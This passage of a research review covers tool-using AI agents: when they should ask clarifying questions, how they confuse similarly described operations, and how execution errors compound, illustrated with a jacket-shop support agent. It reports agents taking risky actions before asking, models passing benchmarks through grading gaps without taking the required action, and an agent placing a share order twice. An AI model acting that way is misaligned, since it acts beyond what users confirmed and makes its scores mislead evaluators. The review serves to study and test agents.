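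In tasks that relied on outside web services, permission to ask questions lowered the agents' scores, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found two main reasons. Some agents began writing malformed calls after switching to conversation, and others mistook a technical error for an unclear request and gave up. Permission to ask seems to have triggered both mistakes, but the study's three conditions can't test this because they don't include complete requests run with and without that permission.

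Agents also tended to act before asking. In operating-system and database tasks where risky actions were available and a value was faulty or a premise false, agents avoided taking a risky action before asking in only about 29% of cases. If the jacket agent ships the green jacket and then asks whether green is all right, the question comes too late, and the run belongs in the "asked nothing" row.

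Success also varied with the simulated user's personality, averaging about 57% with users who avoided giving details and more than 67% with logical, precise ones. Giving the agent a fixed answer to each relevant question keeps this variation out of the test.

### Letting the user correct a wrong guess

Many real customers will correct an agent without being asked. If it writes "I'll send the green one", they reply "no, blue". Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, built a simulated user that can do this. It has a fixed list of preferences that together allow only one correct result. When the agent proposes an answer, the simulated user corrects every part that conflicts with the list. When the agent asks about a preference, the simulated user states it. It answers any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment".

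This lets the tester count wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions separately. On ambiguous trivia questions, GPT-5.4 with no special instruction made 0.81 wrong assumptions and asked 0.12 repeated questions per conversation. When the researchers told it to ask about ambiguity, wrong assumptions fell to 0.28, but repeated questions rose to 1.83. Conversations also grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and accuracy fell from 63% to 60%. On chart-making tasks, the same instruction cut wrong assumptions from 1.16 to 0.73 with almost no repeated questions.

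Simply telling a model to ask can thus replace one problem with another. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also report that the models they prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact.

The fixed list also made the results more stable. When the small model Phi-4 played a free-form user, GPT-5.4's accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. When Phi-4 played the restricted user, GPT-5.4 averaged 62%, with a standard deviation below one point.

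Dutta and colleagues tested question answering, database queries and charts, where a wrong attempt wastes a little of the user's time and the model can try again. A support agent often doesn't get a second try. The jacket tester should therefore allow corrections only before the agent changes the order, and should record the agent's first proposal as well as the final result. Otherwise, an agent that always guesses and relies on the customer to object would look as good as one that asks.

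### A sensible default or a question

HiL-Bench treats success without a question as luck, which is fair for gaps that its designers made impossible to guess. Most everyday gaps are easier to fill. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, and a small trained model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Dutta and colleagues accept any reasonable assumption about details the user doesn't care about. Suri and colleagues illustrate the danger of not asking with a user who wants to text Maya about party supplies. The agent assumes that her default number is the right one, but it is her work phone.

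Much of this disagreement comes down to costs. Suri and colleagues have their agent ask only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the cost of the question. Their formula treats all wrong calls as equally bad. A version that allows for the stakes, and assumes the user always answers correctly, is:

ask if (1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the probability that the default is right, L is the loss from a wrong action, and c is the loss from asking. Suppose the customer leaves out the jacket size, the agent is 95% sure of medium, and a question uses up 1 unit of the customer's patience. If L is 30 units because the shop allows only one exchange per order, guessing has an expected loss of 1.5, so the agent should ask. If L is only 5 because the customer can cancel before the jacket ships, the expected loss is 0.25, so the default is better.

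People sometimes answer incorrectly or unhelpfully, which makes questions less useful. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a case in which a person gives the right answer 80% of the time. If asking a question carries a penalty of 3 units and a wrong repair adds 10, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for asking is only 1, and the robot should never ask if the penalty is 10. By the same formula, doubling the penalty for a wrong repair to 20 while keeping the penalty for asking at 3 raises the threshold from 59% to about 76%.

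When a wrong action could cause a very large loss, asking the user a question may not be enough. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that if an agent's way of checking is fallible, there is a size of loss above which no result of the check could justify acting. The agent should then decline or, in a shop, pass the case to a person.

An agent can also look for the answer before asking. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), if the penalty for each question is small, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while it waits. If the penalty is very large, it searches for much longer before asking.

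Agents ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same incomplete tasks with different descriptions of the user. When the user was described as waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and being allowed to ask raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points. When the user was described as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. An agent that doesn't ask about missing information may therefore be following its instructions.

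The tester should decide which defaults are acceptable before running any tests and write them into the policy. If the default is to send the same size unless the customer asks for another, a request without a size is a control task, and the agent doesn't need to ask about the size. If the policy gives no default and a wrong exchange is costly, the agent should ask, and the tester should count a correct guess as a lucky pass.

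## Giving the agent operations with similar instructions

In the tests with vague or incomplete requests, the agent always had distinct descriptions of `return_item` and `exchange_item`. To test for similar-instruction failures, the tester instead gives the agent a clear request and operations that are hard to tell apart. The tester first has to find out whether anyone could tell those operations apart.

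### Can a careful reader choose?

Two operations can have nearly identical descriptions that still give enough information to choose between them. For example, "Refunds an order that has shipped" and "Refunds an order that has not shipped" differ by one word, but a person who reads both will pick the right one.

An agent can't reliably choose between two similar operations when the text it's given doesn't show which one to use. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`, whose descriptions overlapped. For a request about investment analysis, the answer key expected `get_countries_list`, but the agent chose the other one. The fix was to add a rule that investors' requests go to `get_countries_list`. The agent could hardly have worked out that rule from the original text, so the fault lay with whoever wrote it.

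A careful reader could use either the names or the arguments to tell apart the jacket shop's worst pair of operations. Both descriptions read "Sends an item back", but the names differ, and only `exchange_item` takes the number of a replacement item as an argument. To make the pair impossible to tell apart, the tester would have to give both operations neutral names and the same arguments.

A small test with human readers separates the two cases. The tester gives five people everything the agent sees about the operations: names, descriptions, arguments and any relevant policy. Each person gets two clear requests, one for an exchange and one for a refund, and picks an operation for each or answers "can't tell", without seeing the answer key. They also copy out the phrase that decided each answer, so the tester can spot anyone relying on general knowledge of how shops work.

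If all five people pick the intended operation for both requests, the similarity is decidable. If several choose wrongly or can't tell, it is undecidable. If only one does, it is worth asking five more people. Five people guessing between two operations would all pick the right one for a given request only about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for two people. Both requests are necessary because a reader who always picks `return_item` would seem to be choosing carefully if the tester asked only about refunds.

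Asking people to approve the answer key is a weaker check. *AppSelectBench* (Chen, Solodko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick the right desktop application for a task from a list of 100. Three people reviewed each task in a 10% sample, and the labels scored 99.8% for correctness. But the reviewers could see the label they were judging. One example task is to search for the song "Shape of You" and play it, and the only accepted answer is Spotify. Someone who hadn't seen the label might well have chosen YouTube, which is also on the list.

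The instructions cause the failure in both cases, but responsibility depends on whether the readers could tell which operation was correct. The agent shares responsibility when the similarity is decidable, because it could have chosen correctly. When the similarity is undecidable, even a perfect reader would have to guess, so the developer is responsible and the agent's score is a poor measure of its ability. The main experiment should therefore use decidable pairs.

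### Swapping the competitor

A tester can check whether `return_item` lowers the agent's success by swapping it for another operation in the agent's list. This is better than adding it, which would also make the list longer. The request stays clear throughout, and the description of `exchange_item` stays "Takes back a delivered item and sends out another version".

| Version | Competitor | Its description |
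|---|---|---|
| Similar | `return_item` | "Takes back a delivered item and pays out its price" |
| Distinct | `return_item` | "Refunds the customer in full for a purchase they regret" |
| Unrelated | `update_email` | "Changes the email address stored in the customer's shop account" |

Suppose the agent completes the exchange in 80% of runs with the similar competitor, 88% with the distinct one and 91% with the unrelated one. The completion rate is then 11 percentage points lower with the similar competitor than with the unrelated one. A better description would recover eight of those points. The other three are lost because the list includes a refund operation at all, however well the developer describes it.

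The descriptions in the table all have ten words, and each competitor takes two arguments, so length and complexity are the same in every version. An agent may also favour whichever operation comes first, so in the jacket shop the tester can shuffle the list and use the same set of orders for every version. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) is a good example of this kind of control. It gives models two, three or five candidates, changes one piece of text at a time (the server's name, the operation's name, its description or its arguments), and estimates the effect of position separately.

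For each run, the tester again records the end state and the first database-changing call, because an agent can choose `exchange_item` and still pass the wrong item number. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the tester needs about 200 runs of each version.

### Similarity or quantity?

Many studies make the choice harder by adding operations, which mixes the effect of a longer list with the effect of similar operations. Ghoshal and colleagues, for example, ran models on a set of function-calling tasks with about 500 and about 1,000 operations to choose from. OpenAI's o3-mini chose correctly 71% of the time with the shorter list and 59% with the longer one, and GPT-5 fell from 73% to 68%. The longer list gives the model more text to search and probably also contains more near-duplicates of the right operation, so we can't tell from the scores which of these lowered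 accuracy.

To separate the effects of quantity and similarity, the tester can run the swap at two lengths, say 10 and 100 operations, and fill the rest of the list with unrelated operations. The drop in performance from 10 to 100 operations with an unrelated competitor measures the effect of quantity. The gap in performance between the similar and unrelated competitors at each length measures the effect of similarity. If that gap is wider in the longer list, the two effects reinforce each other.

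*MetaToolAgent* (2026) comes fairly close to such a comparison. Under the same settings, models performed much worse when the candidates were similar to one another than when the researchers sampled them another way.

MetaTool, an earlier benchmark from 2023, has a task that tests whether models can choose between similar tools, such as one for Sudoku and one for Tic-Tac-Toe. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1-mini got 79.6% right on this task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 75.6%, while four small open models got between 49% and 62%. The two larger models did better on another MetaTool task, choosing tools for a particular kind of user, with 84.3% and 83.0%. But that task uses different requests, so similarity between tools may not explain the whole gap. The scores are also too old to describe current agents.

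### What shorter lists do

If long lists confuse agents, showing fewer operations should help. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 370 functions pooled from the Berkeley leaderboard. For each request, a search program ranked the functions and showed the best matches to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to pick exactly one. The researchers compared lists of a fixed length with an adaptive method that decided how many functions to show for each request.

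| List shown to the model | Right function in the list | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one function | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five functions | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Choices from shorter lists were more accurate, but those lists left out the right function more often, and the five-function list did slightly better overall. The 93.1% and 87.1% also come from different sets of requests, because the 93.1% excludes many of the harder requests, where the adaptive lists missed the right function. Among the 78 requests where the search program ranked the right function first, the choice was right 96.2% of the time with adaptive lists and 94.9% with five functions, a difference of one request.

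With the list fixed at five functions, Claude chose correctly in 94.9% of the requests where the search program ranked the right function first, but in only 60.9% of the 23 where it ranked that function second to fifth. List length can't explain this gap. Similarity between functions is a likely reason, since the search program ranked at least one wrong function higher in those 23 requests. Position could be another, since Claude saw the functions in ranked order.

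Some of the errors may not be the model's fault either. The pool includes `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`, but only one function counts as correct for each request. If a request is about a triangle, a person might be unable to choose between the first two, and either might return the right area.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) shortened the agent's list of operations in several ways on 102 invented calendar, email and file tasks. The 100 operations included near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, but also risky, premature and unrelated ones.

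| Operations shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Every operation whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Every operation on the shortest route to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next operation on that route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

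Agents did worse with the keyword lists than with the full list, perhaps because the keyword lists sometimes left out the right operation. That can't explain the 65% result for the list of operations whose inputs were available, because the next correct operation can always run and so was on that list at every step. Agents still did worse with that list than with all 100 operations, so a list's contents clearly matter more than its length.

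The best filter relies on a short specification of what each operation needs and produces. To move a dentist appointment, the agent needs an event number, so the filter shows only `search_events` at first, and only `update_event` once the search has returned the number. The agent has nothing left to choose, so the 99% reflects how well the filter works. The filter also needs a formal statement of the customer's goal. In a real shop, a large part of the agent's job is working out that goal from a request like "I'd like to swap my black jacket".

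### Measuring similarity

The swap needs a competitor that really is similar and another that isn't. The usual measure starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squares. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. With three invented ones per description, the calculation looks like this:

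| Description | Numbers | Similarity to `exchange_item` |
|---|---|---|
| `exchange_item` | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 1.00 |
| `return_item`, similar version | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.96 |
| `return_item`, distinct version | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | 0.48 |
| `update_email` | 0, 0.28, 0.96 | 0.22 |

Each list has a length of 1, so no division is needed. For the similar version, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

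The score can't replace the human readers because it only shows how alike two texts are. The descriptions of refunds for shipped and unshipped orders would probably score very high, though anyone can tell them apart. Two differently worded descriptions of the same job would score lower and might still be impossible to choose between.

Ghoshal and colleagues used this measure to check whether their system, JTPRO, had made similar operations easier to tell apart. JTPRO runs an agent on labelled examples, has a language model diagnose the wrong calls, and rewrites the general instructions and the text of individual operations. In the set of 500 operations, the researchers looked for names that share a prefix, such as `get_user_` or `get_all_`, and found 37 potentially confusing groups covering 109 operations.

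Rewriting the descriptions reduced similarity in only six of the 37 groups, and the average fall across all 37 was 0.012. The largest fall, from 0.668 to 0.502, was in a pair of operations whose names begin with `get_ip_`. The system edited only 55 of the 500 descriptions. The most common edit, in 28 of them, explained how to format an argument. Nine edits stated a preference, five ruled out a use, and three named another operation to use or avoid.

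Grouping by the start of the name is also a crude way to find competing operations. One of the five most improved groups had a similarity of just 0.281 before any rewriting, so its members were not very similar to begin with. The best example of a useful rewrite involves `search` and `web_search`, which this method wouldn't group together because their names start differently. The description of `search` originally read "Perform Google search and get results." JTPRO added details of its country and date filters and an instruction to prefer `web_search` for general queries. A tester should therefore compare every pair of descriptions and give the highest-scoring pairs to the readers.

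### Reading a table of intended and chosen operations

A confusion matrix is a table that shows which operations an agent confused, while similarity scores only predict which ones it might confuse. Each row is the operation the task required, and each column is the first database-changing operation the agent called. The results below are invented and cover 100 runs for each kind of request.

| Intended operation | `return_item` | `exchange_item` | `cancel_order` | No valid call |
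|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return_item` | 95 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `exchange_item` | 17 | 79 | 1 | 3 |
| `cancel_order` | 3 | 0 | 96 | 1 |

Correct choices lie on the diagonal from 95 to 96. The agent issued a refund in 17 runs that called for an exchange but made the opposite mistake only twice. It therefore leans towards `return_item` rather than simply guessing, which would produce errors in both directions. This may be because `return_item` comes first in the list or because "takes back a delivered item" is also true of an exchange. The natural fix is to narrow the description of `return_item`, for instance by adding that it isn't for customers who want a replacement.

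The table can't prove that similarity caused the 17 refunds. To test this, the tester swaps in the unrelated competitor and checks whether those runs now end in an exchange. If they end in "no valid call" instead, the agent would have failed even without the similar operation.

Large tables are easier to read in groups. *AppSelectBench* sorts its 100 applications into 12 categories and finds that 23% of wrong choices fell in the right category. It concludes that models more often mistake the kind of application than confuse similar ones. But if the categories were equal in size, random errors would land in the right category only about 7% of the time, so models did choose similar applications more often than chance would predict. The scoring also accepts any application listed as valid for a task, so many of the closest substitutes don't count as errors. And applications in different categories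 can be similar. For example, models often chose a Windows system tool for a cloud-storage task, and both kinds of software handle files.

*AppSelectBench* also looks for wrong choices that at least three models share. When several models make the same error, such as confusing Edge with Chrome, the cause is more likely to be the operations or the answer key than a quirk of one agent. The human readers should review those pairs first.

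### Overlapping policy rules

Two rules in a policy can apply to the same request, just as two operations can. Suppose the shop's policy requires the agent to refund any item a customer no longer wants, and also to offer a replacement when a customer prefers another colour. Both rules apply to the customer with the black jacket. To test the policy, five people read it along with the request, and each write down what the agent should do. If their answers differ, the policy needs a sentence on which rule comes first.

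Testers can swap rules in the same way. One version of the policy contains both the refund rule and the exchange rule, another replaces the refund rule with an unrelated one of the same length, and a third keeps both and adds "if both apply, exchange the item". Removing a rule can change the right answer, so the tester has to check that an exchange is correct in every version.

A single rule can also have two readings. David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, gave an agent this policy: "Users are generally allowed. Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." They asked it 100 times whether to admit Trudy, who was authorized but untrusted. In 58 of the 98 usable runs, the agent took the policy to reject only users who fail both tests, which lets Trudy in. In 37, it refused her. The researchers expected a refusal, but the policy's wording supports either answer.

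Their method uses such disagreements to find what a prompt left unspecified. It works in four steps:

1. Collect many runs and label each as good or bad, using a benchmark's score or, if there is none, a person's judgement of which behaviour is right.
2. Have a language model break each step's output into features, such as the action taken and the condition given for it.
3. Fit a decision tree, which finds the features that best separate good runs from bad ones.
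4. Have a language model turn those features into corrective sentences and add them to the prompt for that step.

For Trudy, the two most useful features were whether the agent refused and how it expressed the condition. One added sentence is an instruction to refuse if either condition is true. Across four models, the share of correct decisions rose from 50% to between 86% and 99%. The remaining errors may come from the other added sentence, which begins "Only allow a user if they are NOT both unauthorized AND untrusted" and could still be read as allowing Trudy to enter.

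The method can only find faults that make runs differ, so it misses a rule that the agent misreads the same way every time. David and colleagues use a separate check for defects that appear in every run. The features the method finds may also be associated with an outcome without causing it. On one set of questions, the agent left a key name out of its search in 47% of failing runs but also in 67% of successful ones, so that omission alone can't explain the failures. The method also doesn't check new sentences against old ones. In one version, a rule for one step contradicted a rule for another, which is the kind of problem a tester would be trying to remove.

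### Which repairs raised task success

Choosing the right operation more often doesn't guarantee that more tasks succeed, and several of these studies measured only the choice.

| Repair | Effect on choosing correctly | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming operations (Lee and colleagues) | Up 1.3–10.7 points on similar choices, four small models | Up 0.1–2.9 points in the tau-bench shop |
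| Rewriting instructions and descriptions (Ghoshal and colleagues) | Up 5.4–14.0 points with 500 or 1,000 operations | Not measured; fully correct calls up 5.5–13.2 points |
| Showing fewer operations (Repantis and colleagues) | Slightly lower overall than with five | Not measured |
| Showing only the next operation (Babu and Iyer) | Almost no wrong calls | Up 16 points on invented tasks |
| Adding corrective sentences (David and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Up 12.4 points on average across four benchmarks |

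Renaming has the most direct evidence on multi-turn tasks. Lee and colleagues asked each small model 32 times to name an operation from its description and kept the most typical answer. This mainly reduced calls to operations that didn't exist. For Llama 3.1 8B on MetaTool, those errors fell by 80%, while confusions between operations with similar functions fell by 24%. In the tau-bench shop, the same model's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%. Nearly nine in ten tasks still failed, so its main problems evidently had other causes.

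It is hard to tell how much of JTPRO's improvement came from more distinct descriptions. Ghoshal and colleagues compared JTPRO with GEPA, an optimizer that changed only the general instructions. GEPA achieved nearly half of JTPRO's gain in how often GPT-5 chose the right operation from 500, and about two-thirds of the gain with 1,000. These fractions are rough because there were only 121 test requests. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites other work in which rewriting descriptions made agents substantially more reliable, especially when they had many operations to choose from.

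Choosing the right operations more often also helps little when most failures come from wrong arguments. In another of JTPRO's test sets, each request needed about three calls at once. GPT-5 chose the right operations 84.5% of the time, but got both the operations and their arguments right in only 28.8% of cases. JTPRO raised these figures to 86.5% and 33.6%. The tests didn't involve running the calls or having a conversation, so we can't tell from them how many more customers would have received the right jacket.

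Babu and Iyer did measure completed tasks, but the filter's benefit depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks when given all 100 operations and 94% when given only the next one. Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task with the full list, so the filter could only reduce the amount of text and remove a few wrong calls.

The 12.4-point gain from David and colleagues is the broadest result, with a 95% interval of 6.9 to 17.9 points. The benchmarks test following instructions, answering questions and doing research, and most of the repaired faults were gaps in the prompt, such as never telling the agent to check a draft. The gain supports making instructions more specific, but it doesn't show how often agents fail because two operations or two rules look alike. The shop can easily test whether similar descriptions cause its agent's failures by changing only the two descriptions,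 rerunning the same exchange and refund requests, and comparing the final orders as well as the operations chosen.

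## Measuring execution errors when the request and the operation are clear

Execution errors include several faults that need different fixes. Even with a clear request and distinct descriptions, the jacket agent may pass a wrong item number, make its calls in the wrong order, or forget half of the request. A tester can separate these faults by giving the agent the answer piece by piece and recording which pieces raise its success rate.

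### Giving the agent more of the answer

A single exchange needs too little planning for this test, so suppose the customer has two requests. They want to swap the black jacket in order 4471 for a blue one in medium. Once the exchange has gone through, they want to cancel order 4502, a spare jacket that hasn't shipped. The success rates below are invented.

| Help | What the agent receives | Success | Where a rise locates the error |
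|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request only | The customer's messages | 70% | |
| Operations named | "This task needs `cancel_order` and `exchange_item`" | 76% | Choosing operations |
| Arguments supplied too | The order and item numbers for each call | 88% | Filling in arguments |
| Whole plan supplied | Every lookup, confirmation and call, in order | 93% | Planning |

Out of 100 runs with only the clear request, 30 fail. About six of these succeed when the agent is also told which operations to use, another 12 when it is also given the arguments, and five more when it is also given the plan. The other seven fail even though the agent has been told exactly what to do, because it makes errors in carrying out steps or in keeping track of what has happened. For example, it may stop after the exchange and never cancel the spare jacket, pass 1125 when its instructions specify 1124, or repeat an exchange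 that has already gone through.

The tester should put the help in the agent's instructions so that the customer's messages stay the same. The operations should be listed alphabetically, because listing them in the right order would reveal part of the plan. Runs without help should include a neutral note of similar length, in case extra text alone affects the agent. With 50 tasks run ten times at each level, the margin of error on the rise from 70% to 76% is about 5.5 percentage points, so detecting small rises takes more runs.

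The size of each rise also depends on the order in which the tester gives the help. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) defines a task where the agent gets the plan first but must still choose an operation and its arguments for every step. Giving the plan first would probably fix some of the runs that the table attributes to named operations. A tester with enough budget can test both orders and report both sets of results.

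Testers can also divide a task into smaller steps. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses planning software to supply the correct output of each subroutine, such as the list of legal moves in the current state. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) separate judging whether the rules allow a change to a flight reservation from making the change. The jacket tester could likewise add a level at which the agent is told that the exchange is allowed. If success rises at that level, the agent had been misjudging the policy.

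A rise from supplying the arguments can also have several causes. The agent may never have looked up the item number, or it may have looked it up and then ignored the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these errors using 750 questions that require a lookup. Each lookup returns a value that differs from the one a model probably remembers, so the answer shows whether the model used the result. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used the result properly in 86.3% of cases. It skipped the lookup in 11.8%, ignored the result in 1.7% and invented extra data in 0.1%. Skipping was the most common error for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. These are single questions about subjects such as medicine and law, which a model may try to answer from memory. A shop's agent has no memory of item numbers, so it may skip fewer lookups.

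### How small errors add up

An agent that seldom makes a mistake at any one step can still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, then:

P(no error in t steps) = p^t

At 99% per step, the probability of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

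number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a short test, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability. A support conversation might need about ten steps, so 99% per step would be good enough for most purposes, but 95% would not.

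The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that errors at one step don't affect the others, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real conversations don't fit these assumptions well. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on conversations with three linked requests. The best agent resolved 69.6% of the individual requests and completed 39.8% of the full conversations. It would have completed at most 34% if the three requests had succeeded or failed independently, so the failures must have clustered in some conversations, perhaps because those were harder. All nine models also did worse on the follow-up requests than on the opening one, so the success rate wasn't constant either.

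### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn contains one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and give the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct replies are 12 and then 7. The model is given all the knowledge it needs in the dictionary and is told which word to look up in each turn, so any mistake is an execution error.

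They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that answered without first reasoning in text. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But by turn 15, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have reached that point only at turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, even though small models already have the knowledge and planning ability the task needs.

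Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so a single early slip couldn't make every later turn count as an error. Two other possible causes of the decline are the growing length of the conversation and the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it.

To separate these two explanations, they replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell for both large and small models. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely,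 which contradicts the independence assumption.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same thing for long written answers. Changing the correctness of the earlier text changed the accuracy of what followed, and length had a separate effect. The overall share of errors mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten items. So one wrong item number early in a support conversation could lead to further errors, and a tester who counts every wrong call as a separate fault will overstate how often the agent makes errors that earlier mistakes didn't cause.

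### Does reasoning solve the problem?

Letting the models reason before each reply removed the effect in the running-sum task. The Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers while reasoning, which may be why the errors did no harm. Telling models to check their previous total was less effective. It helped the Gemma3 models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 models.

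Reasoning models can also carry out very long sequences. When Sinha and colleagues put all the words into one message, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones are stronger. A current agent is therefore unlikely to fail a ten-step exchange merely because small errors accumulate over trivial steps. But steps in a shop are harder than adding two-digit numbers, and the researchers warn that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

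Other work suggests that reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems before asking for an answer, and performance dropped by 10–20%. The new answers tended to contain errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts, even after a model had received feedback or had correctly checked the earlier attempt. These results may differ from those for the running sum because a failed attempt at the same problem offers a wrong method to copy, whereas every turn of the running sum needs a fresh lookup.

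Sinha and colleagues also looked at how often agents kept repeating or building on their own mistakes, using failed runs from three agent benchmarks that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures in GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective, and nobody reran the failures with the mistakes removed.

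An agent can also lose track of which step it is on, even when it does the work itself correctly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter, adding one at every step, while doing other processing. Inserting blocks of text into the conversation harmed the counter far more than it harmed the processing. With a counter to read back, though, models can carry out many steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents its run of 196 dependent calls, which together compute a checksum, as evidence that the p^t formula is too pessimistic. It made the individual calculations reliable by repeating them and comparing the answers.

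These results suggest keeping old mistakes out of the agent's view. In the running-sum task, showing the model only its most recent turns let it continue for longer, but only because the last total contains everything it needs. With the same method, the shop's agent would lose the order number. *LEAD* (2026) found that giving the model each step separately improved reliability more than shortening the text did. But a model still needs some of the surrounding steps to notice and correct an error.

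### Comparing what the agent did with whether it passed

Real tasks don't supply a plan at every turn, so testers also need a way to spot execution errors in ordinary benchmark runs. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 models on the Berkeley multi-turn tests by recording the type of action the agent took as well as whether it passed. It sorts the agent's outputs into four classes, which are calling an operation, asking for information, refusing, and asking for confirmation. The correct class depends on the test category. Base and long-context items require a call, missing-argument items require a request for information, and missing-function items require a refusal.

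Their main measure, Gold Action Recall, uses the whole conversation:

Gold Action Recall = conversations with the right kind of action in any turn ÷ all conversations

Zhao and colleagues compare recall with accuracy, the share of conversations that passed the benchmark's grading. When accuracy exceeds recall, some conversations passed even though the agent never took the right kind of action. When recall is far above accuracy, the agent usually took the right kind of action but failed for another reason, such as a wrong operation, a wrong argument or a lost detail. The researchers call this an execution failure, which is broader than "execution error" in this report because it includes choosing the wrong operation.

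| Model | Base: made a call / passed | Missing argument: asked / passed | Missing function: refused / passed | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 99.0% / 57.0% | 44.0% / 41.5% | 65.5% / 52.0% | 51.6% |
| gpt-5 | 100% / 53.0% | 97.5% / 41.0% | 40.0% / 47.0% | 47.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100% / 78.5% | 85.5% / 62.5% | 37.0% / 69.5% | 69.4% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 100% / 79.0% | 19.5% / 65.5% | 10.0% / 73.5% | 71.8% |

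On base items, gpt-5.4 made a call in 99% of conversations but passed only 57%. For all 26 models, the call rate was at least 17 points higher than the pass rate on the base and long-context items. From the pass rate alone, a tester couldn't tell whether a model was failing to call operations or calling them wrongly.

xLAM-2-8b, a small Salesforce model trained for calling operations, showed the opposite pattern on missing arguments. Its overall score of 71.8% was among the highest, yet it asked for the missing argument in only 19.5% of conversations. It passed 65.5% of them, so in at least 46% it passed without asking for the argument. This is possible because the grading skips the turn in which the agent should have asked, as Liu and Han found. In most missing-function items where the model didn't refuse, it called the withheld operation. In one, it placed an order for shares with an unavailable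 operation, then placed the same order again once the operation was restored.

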